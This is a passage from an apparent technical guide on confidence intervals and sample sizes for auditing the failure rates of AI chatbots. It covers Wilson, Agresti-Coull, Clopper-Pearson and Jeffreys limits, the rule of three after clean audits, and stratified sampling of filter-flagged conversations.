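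Their results for width favour Wilson. Averaged over all true rates, the Wilson interval is almost the same width as the Wald interval but has much better coverage. Up to a sample size of about 20, the Agresti-Coull interval is on average 2 to 4 percentage points wider than the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose width is close to Wilson's. The gap starts to shrink above about 30. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), a later theoretical analysis, gives the same ordering. It shows that Wilson's coverage fluctuates around the nominal level, while the Agresti-Coull interval has higher coverage and is the widest of the five intervals compared.

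#### The disagreement over samples of 40 or fewer

Because of the width results, Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they considered the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals comparable and recommended Agresti-Coull because it is the easiest to present. Agresti and Coull had proposed their interval in 1998 for small samples as well.

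Agresti and Coull replied that the width comparison was a little unfair. They argued that if the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals need corrections near 0% and 100%, the comparison should use the corrected versions. They made that comparison and reported that the corrected intervals were still shorter than theirs, though by less. The only exception was at sample sizes below 10, where the corrected Jeffreys interval was wider than theirs. They called the recommendations reasonable and said they would use Wilson's interval in statistical practice and their own in elementary teaching. Brown and colleagues agreed that the Agresti-Coull interval is ideal when simplicity matters most, but preferred Wilson's if the need for simplicity "can be relaxed even a little".

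Little disagreement remains, and neither position gives a reason to treat a sample size of 40 as a boundary in a safety audit. The judgement that the methods are comparable above 40 rests on averages over all true error rates, most of which are far from zero. When an audit finds no failures, the Agresti-Coull upper limit is about a fifth higher than Wilson's, however many outputs the reviewers read.

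#### Should 95% mean "about 95%" or "at least 95%"?

Three other statisticians who commented on the 2001 paper raised a more basic objection. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%", and Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta asked why too much coverage should be considered as bad as too little. On that view, Wilson's interval is defective because its coverage is below 95% at many true rates.

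Brown and colleagues answered that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a stated 95% usually means roughly 95% anyway, and that guaranteeing coverage makes intervals wider. The first argument is persuasive for AI audits, where reviewers' mistakes and imperfect sampling can easily matter more than a few percentage points of coverage. The argument about width is weaker when errors are rare. Corcoran and Mehta calculated average widths at n = 25 for an interval developed by Blyth, Still and Casella, whose coverage never falls below 95%. It was shorter on average than Agresti-Coull at true error rates below 20%, and shorter than Wilson below 10%. Brown and colleagues noted that at other rates it can be about 10% longer than Wilson. Calculating it requires a specialised program, which is probably why few auditors have heard of it.

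Casella's remedy was a continuity correction to Wilson's interval (SciPy's "wilsoncc" option). Brown and colleagues rejected it even for people who want guaranteed coverage, because they found the corrected intervals extremely conservative and less efficient than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Simulations for AI evaluation

Three recent papers tested interval methods with AI evaluation in mind, and they do not all recommend the same one. In the simulations described here, the outputs are independent of one another. (Related outputs need other methods.)

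Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 evaluations at each rate, for sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They calculated five intervals for each evaluation: normal-approximation, bootstrap (from resampling the data), Wilson, Clopper-Pearson, and Bayesian with a uniform prior, which treats all true rates as equally plausible beforehand. They did not test Agresti-Coull. Wilson and the Bayesian interval had close to the nominal coverage even in small samples, and they recommend either. The 95% normal-approximation interval had 92.5% coverage at n = 100.

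The Bayesian interval was almost certain to pass this test, because a 95% Bayesian interval is mathematically guaranteed to have an average coverage of exactly 95%, at any sample size, if the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues recognised that this match matters and repeated the experiment with other distributions of true rates. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this faded as the samples grew.

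For rare errors, the bigger problem is that coverage is averaged over true error rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Only about one in a hundred of these rates is below 1%, so an interval could fail badly for safe systems and still have good average coverage. This happens with the normal-approximation interval. Its average coverage at n = 100 is 92.5%, but its coverage at a true error rate of 1% is about 63%, because 37% of such audits find no errors and give an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues also tested fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 simulated datasets for each, and saw much the same behaviour, but the lowest error rate among these is 5%.

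*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* examined fixed success rates from 50% to 95%, with samples of 10 to 250, and reported coverage for each combination. Wilson's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but it fell to 89% with 11 items and a success rate of 95%. Agresti-Coull's coverage never fell below 92.5% and was routinely above 95%. The Wald interval's coverage was only 66% with 20 items and a success rate of 95%. The paper prefers Agresti-Coull for its simplicity and high coverage, and calls Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable alternatives.

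Wilson's low point in that study has the same cause as its dips in the audit of 50. With 2 errors in 11 items, the interval starts at 5.1%, so it just excludes the true error rate of 5%. With 2 errors in 12 items, it starts at 4.7% and includes the true rate. The study didn't cover the deepest dip, which occurs when an audit would find 0.18 errors on average, because its smallest sample and lowest error rate give an average of 0.5.

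The widest set of methods is in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which tested eleven intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. It used 12 pass rates from 2% to 98% and samples of 15 to 100, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each setting. These are the results for the four strongest methods:

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting | Average width (points) | Interval score (lower is better) |
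|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 0.244 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 0.239 |
| Another Bayesian interval | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 | 0.245 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 0.248 |

The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true rate. At 95% confidence the penalty is 40 times the distance of the miss, so a narrow miss adds little to the score. Jeffreys has the best score, by a small margin. The paper still recommends Wilson because its author prefers a frequentist method for consistency, and Jeffreys is Bayesian. In a second test, which drew small samples from the results of real benchmarks, Wilson's average coverage was 95.8%.

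That recommendation is sound for the settings tested, but it doesn't support choosing Wilson over Agresti-Coull, because the comparison left out Agresti-Coull. The comparison also provides little evidence about very safe systems. The lowest error rate tested was 2%, and Wilson's worst dip in coverage occurs below that, at about 1.2% even with the smallest sample of 15.

The papers' preferences therefore depend partly on which methods they included and partly on whether they gave more weight to average or worst-case coverage. These two criteria also favor different methods when errors are rare. For an audit of 50, coverage averaged over all true rates between 0% and 1% is 94.0% for Wilson, which is close to its target, and 99.5% for Agresti-Coull, which is much too cautious. The worst-case coverage in the same range is 83.8% for Wilson and 98.6% for Agresti-Coull, so Agresti-Coull does better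 by that measure. An auditor who evaluates many systems over the years might reasonably care about the average, but it is less reassuring for a single system with a fixed, unknown failure rate, because it includes coverage at rates other than that system's own.

### Choosing an interval by its purpose

Whatever the choice, auditors should make it before they count the errors. Every coverage figure above assumes that one formula applies to all possible counts. Somebody who calculates both intervals and publishes the narrower one is using a third method, whose coverage nobody has checked. (Choosing by sample size is fine, since n is known in advance.)

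Wilson is the best default for a two-sided estimate. It is narrower than Agresti-Coull, its coverage is close to 95% on average, and when errors are rare, the intervals that miss the true error rate overstate it rather than understate it. If the report relies on the lower limit and the review finds only one to three errors, the modified lower limit is better. An audit with 1 failure in 50 would then report 0.10% to 10.5% instead of 0.35% to 10.5%. The auditor should plan for the correction in advance and name it in the report, because standard software will not reproduce it.

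Agresti-Coull is a good choice when errors are rare and you want a cautious interval. However, its lower limit is less informative and is still zero after one failure in 50. Its coverage can also fall below 95%. Casella showed that this happens with 100 items at some true rates in the middle of the range, and Agresti and Coull acknowledged that with only 5 items coverage can drop below 90%. An auditor who has promised a client or regulator at least 95% coverage at every possible rate needs an exact method such as Clopper-Pearson.

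**For a calculation by hand** at 95% confidence, the rounded Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two errors and two non-errors, is the easiest to remember. If the reviewers found no errors, Wilson's upper limit of 3.84 / (n + 3.84) is even less work, but an auditor who plans to use it must be prepared to use Wilson's full formula if the reviewers find any errors.

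## How to set an upper limit on a failure rate, including after no failures

A developer who publishes an audit usually wants to claim that fewer than U% of conversations contain the failure. That claim is wrong only if the true rate is U% or higher, so the lower end of the interval doesn't matter. The auditor needs a one-sided upper limit from a method that would put the limit at or above the true rate in a stated share of repeated audits.

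A one-sided 95% upper limit can be lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, because it allows the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 2.5% at each end. With Wilson's formula, the auditor replaces z = 1.96 with 1.645 and keeps only the upper end, which is also the upper end of the two-sided 90% interval. After no failures in 50, this lowers the limit from 7.1% to 5.1%.

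### Why good two-sided coverage is not enough

Two-sided coverage does not distinguish between intervals that are too high and intervals that are too low. For example, the Wald interval has 95.2% coverage when n = 100 and the true rate is 10.6%, but it lies entirely below the true rate in 3.9% of audits and entirely above it in 0.8%. Someone using only the upper end would therefore be wrong in 3.9% of audits instead of the nominal 2.5%.

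Brown and colleagues wrote that the two-sided methods they studied make "compensating one-sided errors". These errors come from skewness. When failures are rare, the possible counts bunch up near zero with a long tail above, so a symmetrical bell curve fits the two sides differently. In a two-sided interval the errors largely cancel, and most of the remaining error comes from counts being whole numbers. A one-sided limit keeps the error from skewness because there is no error on the other side to offset it.

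*One-sided confidence intervals in discrete distributions* (Cai, 2005) examines this problem and constructs a new interval with correction terms for skewness. As Brown and colleagues summarise the general result, the Wald and Wilson methods do not give the right coverage on each side, even to a first approximation in large samples, but the Jeffreys interval (defined below) does.

*Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (Liu and Kott, 2009) compared ten one-sided methods, including Cai's, at n = 30. It plotted lower limits, but subtracting a lower limit on the success rate from one gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so the results for high success rates also apply to low failure rates. Wilson's upper limits usually cover low failure rates more than 95% of the time, with some dips below. Cai's interval did well almost everywhere, but its coverage dropped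 to 88% at one low failure rate. Dips like that come from audits that find no failures, which is the result a safety auditor most needs to handle correctly.

### The exact limit after zero failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent reviews find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 reviews this is 36.4% at a true rate of 2%, so a clean audit is hardly evidence against 2%. At 10% it is only 0.5%. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

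$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 50 the limit is 5.8%, or about 1,160 of the company's 20,000 conversations.

The well-known shortcut follows from writing 0.05 as e^(−2.996), which turns the formula into

$$U = 1 - e^{-2.996/n} \approx \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because 1 − e^(−y) is close to y when y is small. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand made popular in a 1983 medical paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Both approximations round upwards, so the rule never gives a limit below the exact one. It gives 30% instead of 25.9% for 10 reviews, 6% instead of 5.8% for 50, and 1% instead of 0.99% for 300. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30, as a reminder when somebody reports a complication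 rate of zero. For 97.5% confidence the 3 becomes 3.7, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand give an example involving a contrast agent for X-rays, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described no reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The report does not show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one, because a group of 167 patients given the old agent would have no reactions 78% of the time.

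The same arithmetic appears in AI evaluation. Clinicians found no failures in 600 conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, and Stamatis and colleagues gave an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate, which equals 3/600. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a fault detector on 20 components of a simulated system with no planted faults, and it raised no false alarms that met their criterion. They had decided beforehand to accept the detector only if the one-sided exact 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate was at most 20%. The limit was 13.9%, so the detector passed, but they noted that this did not mean it has no false positives.

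For another count of 0 in 20, Zhu and Chang reported a two-sided exact interval, which ends at 16.8%. Both limits are correct, but a reader needs to know which kind a report gives. *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page in the manual for GraphPad's statistics program, explains that a two-sided "95%" interval provides 97.5% confidence when the count is zero, because the lower end is 0% and cannot be too high, which leaves only the 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

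An auditor who intends to claim an upper limit should commit to the one-sided limit before the review and use it for every count. Planning a two-sided interval and switching to the one-sided limit if the count is zero weakens the guarantee. For example, if the true rate is just above 5.8%, 5% of audits of 50 items find no failures and report a limit that is too low. Another 2.5% find seven or more failures and report a two-sided interval that starts too high, so coverage drops to 92.5%.

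When reviewers want an upper limit on the combined rate of several kinds of failure, it is better to count the conversations with any of them than to add the separate limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities. Suppose reviewers look for ten kinds of failure in the same 50 conversations and find none. Adding ten limits of 5.8% gives 58% for the share of conversations with at least one of the ten. But 0 of the 50 conversations had any of these failures, so the limit on that share is 5.8%.

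### One or two failures: the Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys limits

Clopper and Pearson extended the exact calculation to any count in 1934. Their one-sided 95% upper limit after x failures is the rate at which the chance of finding x or fewer is 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,U^k(1-U)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

When x = 0, this is the formula for an audit with no failures. For 1 failure in 50, the left side is (1 − U)⁵⁰ + 50U(1 − U)⁴⁹, which equals 0.05 when U is 9.1%. The two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, and its lower end is the failure rate at which the chance of x or more failures is 0.025. The interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6% for 1 failure in 50 and from 0.49% to 13.7% for 2 in 50.

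The guarantee follows from the definition of the limit. The limit rises with the number of failures found, so for any true rate p there is a largest count c whose limit is below p. The limit is too low only when an audit finds c or fewer failures. If the true rate equaled the limit for c, the chance of finding c or fewer would be 5% by definition. Because p is higher than that, such low counts are less likely, so the chance that the limit is too low is below 5%.

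The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics. The auditor starts with a prior distribution for the failure rate, updates it with the audit results, and reads the limits off the updated (posterior) distribution. The prior is usually a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After x failures in n reviews, it becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so a and b act like counts of failures and sound outputs already seen. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), so the one-sided 95% upper limit is the 95th percentile of Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2). The two-sided 95% interval is 0.22% to 9.0% for 1 failure in 50 reviews and 0.84% to 12.2% for 2.

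Clopper-Pearson limits are beta percentiles too, so SciPy computes either in one line:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

x, n = 0, 50
print(beta.ppf(0.95, x + 1, n - x))          # Clopper-Pearson: 0.0582
print(beta.ppf(0.95, x + 0.5, n - x + 0.5))  # Jeffreys: 0.0375
```

These are the one-sided 95% upper limits for an audit of 50:

| Failures in 50 | Clopper-Pearson | Agresti-Coull | Wilson | Jeffreys |
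|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |

Wilson's 95% upper limit is slightly too low after an audit that finds no failures. If the true failure rate is just above 5.1%, 7.2% of 50-item audits find no failures and give a limit below the true rate, when a 95% method should allow at most 5%. For true rates up to 12.1%, one-sided coverage falls below 95% only in three narrow ranges, each between Wilson's limit for some count and the exact limit for that count: 5.1% to 5.8%, 8.5% to 9.1%, and 11.4% to 12.1%. The problem remains in larger audits. As the number of items n grows, Wilson's limit after zero failures approaches 2.71/n, about a tenth below the exact limit, and the highest chance of a limit that is too low approaches 6.7%.

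When an audit of 46 or more outputs finds no failures, the upper end of Wilson's two-sided 95% interval, 3.84 / (n + 3.84), is above the exact 97.5% limit, which Agresti and Coull give as 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 0 failures in 50, the two values are 7.13% and 7.11%. An auditor who has already published a two-sided Wilson interval for such an audit can therefore quote its upper end as a 97.5% limit. With 1 or 2 failures in 50, the upper end is slightly below the exact limit (10.5% against 10.6%, and 13.5% against 13.7%).

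The Agresti-Coull upper limit is cautious after zero failures, when it is higher than the exact limit, and nearly equal to the exact limit after one. After two it is slightly too low, but the chance that it falls below the true failure rate rises only to about 5.4%. The general formula matters here because the rounded version gives an upper limit of 7.9% after zero failures.

The Jeffreys limit does surprisingly badly after no failures, given its good one-sided behaviour in large samples. After no failures in 50 it is 3.8%, but at a true rate just above that, 15% of audits of that size find no failures. Brown and colleagues noticed that the Jeffreys upper limit is what the Clopper-Pearson formula would give for half a failure fewer than the reviewers found. The difference hardly matters when the count is 20, but when the count is zero it means using a count of minus one half. For two-sided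 intervals, they replaced the Jeffreys upper limit at zero with the Clopper-Pearson one.

Other refinements fail at the same point. Cai's formula gives 4.0% for a clean audit of 50, and 13% of audits would find nothing at a true rate just above it. The mid-P method, which Agresti and Coull consider reasonable even when the rate may be very close to zero, counts only half the probability of the observed result. After zero failures its one-sided 95% limit solves ½(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 4.5% for n = 50, and the chance of a clean audit at that rate is 10%. (Liu and Kott substituted the Clopper-Pearson limit for mid-P in this case.)

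### The dispute over "exact" methods

Despite its name, an "exact" 95% interval often has coverage well above 95%, though never below it. Many statisticians regard this excess as a fault.

Agresti and Coull compared the average coverage of two-sided 95% intervals over all true rates from 0% to 100%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval averaged 99.0% at n = 5 and 96.9% at n = 50, while Wilson's averaged 95.5% and 95.2%. At n = 50, Wilson's coverage was the closer of the two to 95% for 96% of true rates. Agresti and Coull thought that most practitioners understand "95%" as average performance over many problems, not as the worst case, and they preferred the narrower Wilson interval for most applications. Brown and colleagues called Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not insist on guaranteed coverage. But *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial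 proportion* (2013) reports that exact intervals are still widely used, Clopper-Pearson by far the most.

The other side can appeal to the definition of a confidence interval, which, as Agresti and Min (2001) note in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, traditionally requires at least the nominal coverage at every possible true value. In their comment on the 2001 paper, Corcoran and Mehta asked whether you would rather hire a fortune teller whose record beats her claims or one whose record falls short of them. They and Casella wanted shorter intervals than Clopper-Pearson's with the same guarantee. Such intervals exist because a two-sided method can divide its 5% error probability unequally between the two ends. But Thulin and Zwanzig, in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests*, show that several of these methods lack strict nestedness,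 so lowering the confidence level does not always shorten the interval. They also prove that Clopper-Pearson is optimal among the methods that have this property.

Most of this argument does not apply to an upper limit. There is only one end, so the 5% chance of error cannot be divided unequally between two. Among limits that never fall as the count of failures rises, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is also the lowest that guarantees at most a 5% chance of being below the true rate. For example, a lower limit of 5.5% after no failures in 50 would break the guarantee. If the true rate were 5.6%, then 5.6% of audits would find no failures and report a limit that is too low. The same reasoning works for every other count.

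A safety claim needs an upper limit with guaranteed coverage, because the claim concerns one system and not an average over many. A limit that is too low is also the more harmful error, because it makes the system look safer than it is. After a review of 50 cases with no failures, the guaranteed limit is 0.7 percentage points higher than the Wilson limit.

Biased samples and reviewers' mistakes add to the formula's own error, so they are a poor reason to start from an upper limit that is known to be too low at some failure rates. Brown and colleagues' point that statistical models are only approximately true therefore carries less weight here, especially since the exact limit after zero failures is easier to calculate than any of the alternatives.

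### How the prior drives the Bayesian answer

Unlike a confidence limit, a 95% Bayesian upper limit means that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, given the prior and the audit. Many readers want that statement, but after zero failures the limit depends heavily on the prior.

Winkler and colleagues show that after a count of zero, the result depends heavily on which "noninformative" prior is used. Statisticians often pick such a prior to keep their own opinions out of the result, and in many problems the choice among them makes little difference. The paper considers priors of the form Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1, which include the uniform prior (a = 1) and the Jeffreys prior (a = 1/2). In the contrast-agent example, the 95th percentile of the posterior was 1.8% with the uniform prior and approached zero as a approached 0. For a sample of 20 with no failures,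 it ranged from almost zero to 13.3%.

Under the updating rule, the posterior after zero failures is Beta(a, a + n). The limit is sensitive to the prior because the first parameter, which represents the number of failures, comes entirely from the prior. For the audit of 50, the uniform prior amounts to one imaginary failure and gives a limit of 5.7%, while the Jeffreys prior amounts to half a failure and gives 3.8%.

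Winkler and colleagues recommend building the prior from existing knowledge. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is implausible for reactions to a contrast agent. For the new agent, they set the prior mean at the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assumed a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95th percentile of the updated distribution is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

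That calculation is legitimate, but in a safety audit, the same prior for a chatbot's failure rate would let an auditor announce a limit of 0.75% before reading any conversations. Fifty reviews with no failures would lower it to about 0.27%, compared with an exact limit of 5.8%. The low limit would come mostly from the prior, and a regulator who did not share the developer's opinion of the chatbot would have no reason to accept it. An informative prior suits a team making its own decisions, or a case where earlier audits of a very similar system justify it. For a public claim, the exact limit is safer. A Bayesian who wants to convince sceptics can use the uniform prior, which gives almost the same limit after no failures.

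Winkler and colleagues also object that an upper limit, whichever method produced it, can understate a risk when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The family needed to know the probability that she was ill, which depends on the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 0.023%. For a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, this "conservative" figure gives a probability of illness below 2%. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate, the posterior mean of 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%, so using the upper limit understated the danger to the child. An upper limit suits a claim that failures are rarer than U, but it gives too optimistic a result in calculations where a higher error rate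 makes the outcome look better.

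## How many outputs to review, and how to draw them

The 5.8% limit after a clean audit of 50 applies only to the conversations the reviewers could have drawn. If they drew from the March records, it doesn't extend to April, when the developer may have changed the model or its instructions. Before choosing a sample size, an auditor should write down which conversations the claim covers, including the dates and the version of the system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, in which test results support a claim only for the population, versions and period tested.

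The auditor also has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or whole tasks. If 1% of conversations contain one bad message each, and the average conversation has 20 messages, the failure rate is 1% per conversation and 0.05% per message. A reader who mistakes the per-message rate for the per-conversation rate will think failed conversations are twenty times rarer than they are. Drawing messages at random also over-represents long conversations, because each draw is three times as likely to come from a conversation of 60 messages as from one of 20.

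A written definition of the error has to settle in advance how to count borderline cases. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), people graded transcripts of AI agents for signs that the test was flawed, from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects the result). For one kind of flaw, 32 of 298 transcripts had a grade of 2 or 3, and another 31 had a grade of 1, for "potential" evidence. The rate is 11% if only grades 2 and 3 count, and 21% if grade 1 counts too. An auditor who decides this after reading the transcripts can choose which rate to report.

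Every conversation in the population needs the same chance of selection. The simplest way is to number all 20,000 and have a program pick 50 at random, saving the random seed so that someone else can repeat the draw. The first 50 in the log, or 50 that users complained about, would not be a random sample. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that inspect_ai, a framework for testing language models, can shuffle the test items but does not do so by default, so anyone who stops partway through has tested only the items listed first. Benchmarks raise a similar problem even when run in full. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the sample must be large enough and that the test prompts must also resemble real use.

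### Sample sizes for a clean audit

The exact limit after no failures also works backwards. An auditor who wants to claim a failure rate below U, at 95% confidence, needs this many reviews without a failure:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-U)}$$

| Upper limit wanted | Clean reviews needed | The limit as a share of 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
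| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |

An audit of 50 falls short even of the 5% claim. Each tenfold cut in the limit takes about ten times the reading, and at ten minutes per conversation, 2,995 reviews would occupy one person for about 500 hours. (Mohl and colleagues planned about 75 reviews instead of 59 for a 5% limit, because they assumed that reviewers would miss a fifth of the flaws.)

Kaur measures the same difficulty by how much a clean result should change our beliefs about the error rate. Suppose a model answers none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, harmfully. That result is only 0.07 times as likely at a true rate of 1% as at 0.5%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is 0.77 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly distinguishes those two rates.

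### The chance that a good system fails

A plan of 59 reviews with no failures permitted rarely passes a system that fails 5% of the time, but it also often fails to confirm that a good system is below that limit. At a true rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, the chance of 59 clean reviews is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%, so about 45% of audits find at least one failure and cannot support the claim. Srivastava's procedure classifies the claim as unresolved in these cases. The rate might be above 5%, but the audit has not shown that it is.

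The remedy is to permit a failure or two and read more. With one failure permitted, a 5% limit takes 93 reviews instead of 59. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives the general rule: the chance that a system passes is the binomial probability, at its true rate, of finding no more failures than the plan permits. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, that works out as follows:

| Failures permitted | Reviews | Passes at a true rate of 0.5% | Passes at 1% | Passes at 2% |
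|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 92% | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 98% | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 99% | 93% | 63% |

At 90% confidence, the same limit requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, gives 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials for zero, one, two and three failures respectively.

The number of reviews needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. A system with a true rate of 1% needs 124 reviews to have at least an 80% chance of passing. At 2% it needs 234 reviews, with up to six failures permitted, and at 3% it needs about 600. A developer who expects a rate of 3% would probably do better to fix the chatbot or claim a higher limit.

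Separate claims about several groups also need more reviews, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the company wants to state a 5% limit for each of ten languages and be 95% confident that all ten hold. The usual correction (Bonferroni's) allows each claim a tenth of the 5% chance of being wrong, which raises the clean reviews needed per language from 59 to 104, or 1,040 in all. *Available Guardrails* regards this as the milder problem, since the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, whereas a narrow margin between the true rate and the limit can require far more reviews.

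### Sample sizes for estimating a rate

Some audits only want to know roughly what the error rate is. The natural target is then the half-width of the interval, and the sample size depends on the rate itself. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* gives sizes for the 95% Agresti-Coull interval, stated there for success rates and here for the matching error rates:

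| Expected error rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 93 | 314 |
| 10% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 20% | 61 | 245 | 983 |

(The 93 for an error rate of 5% matches the 93 reviews for one permitted failure only by coincidence.) Halving the half-width from 5 points to 2.5 takes three to four times as many reviews. Mohl and colleagues chose about 200 transcripts, enough for a half-width below 5 points if the true rate is under 10%. For a safety failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, though, an estimate within 5 points is useless, and it makes more sense to plan around an upper limit on the rate.

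These sample sizes count only the cases that enter the calculation. Suppose the company wants to know what share of real failures an automated filter catches, and expects about 90%. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points requires 145 real failures. If 1% of conversations are failures, reviewers would have to read about 14,500 random ones to find them. Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed flaws to test their automated scanners, and calculated that they would have to read about 1,000 transcripts if a flaw was present in 10% of them. They drew extra transcripts from those the scanners had flagged, but still had trouble reaching 100.

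### Drawing from flagged and unflagged conversations

Reading more of the suspicious cases is a sensible use of reviewers' time, provided the calculations account for it. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The auditor divides the population into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each one.

Suppose a filter flags 200 of the company's 20,000 conversations. Reviewers read a random 50 of the flagged ones and find the failure in 30. The filter's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about 60%, so the flagged group contains about 120 failures. Those 50 reviews provide no information about the failures the filter missed, because those are all among the 19,800 unflagged conversations.

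So the reviewers also read 100 unflagged conversations and find no failures. Wilson's two-sided 95% upper limit is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%, which is about 730 of the 19,800. (The exact one-sided 95% limit is 2.95%, or about 580.) If the filter missed 730 failures, it caught only 14% of the total (120 of 850), even though the reviewers found none that it missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned that in document searches, a small sample of the documents a search left behind may contain nothing relevant and give a false impression that the search found everything.

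To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each group's observed rate by the group's share of the population:

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_j W_j\,\hat{p}_j = 0.01 \times 60\% + 0.99 \times 0\% = 0.6\%$$

Pooling the counts instead gives 30 failures in 150 reviews, or 20%, which would mean 4,000 faulty conversations. The Wilson interval for the pooled count, 14% to 27%, doesn't correct this error, because it estimates the failure rate in a mixture that is one-third flagged conversations, when only 1% of the population is flagged. Pooling can also make a system look better than the evidence supports. If the reviewers had found no failures in either group, the pooled upper limit would be 2.5%, lower than the 3.7% for the unflagged conversations alone, even though these make up 99% of the population.

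The distortion can be large. To build a test set for detecting money laundering, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, kept all 1,251 illicit transactions from a collection of about a million and sampled two legitimate ones for each. A program that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% on the reduced set and 0.123% on the full one. They recover the second figure by counting each sampled transaction once for every transaction it represents in the full set, which is the same weighting in another form.

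In the chatbot audit, each flagged conversation reviewed represents 200/50 = 4 conversations, and each unflagged one represents 198. One failure among the 100 unflagged conversations reviewed would therefore raise the estimated total number of failures from 120 to 318. Working this out in advance shows where the uncertainty comes from.

For an interval, *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter* (2021) combines the Wilson limits of the separate strata. Applied to a single weighted rate, the approach gives an upper limit of

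$$\hat{\theta} + \sqrt{\sum_j W_j^2\,(u_j - \hat{p}_j)^2}$$

where $u_j$ is the Wilson upper limit in group j. The lower limit subtracts the corresponding distances below each observed rate. Here the interval is 0.46% to 4.3%, or roughly 90 to 850 conversations. It is an approximation. An auditor who needs a guaranteed upper limit can calculate an exact 97.5% limit for each group and add the two numbers of conversations, which gives about 860.

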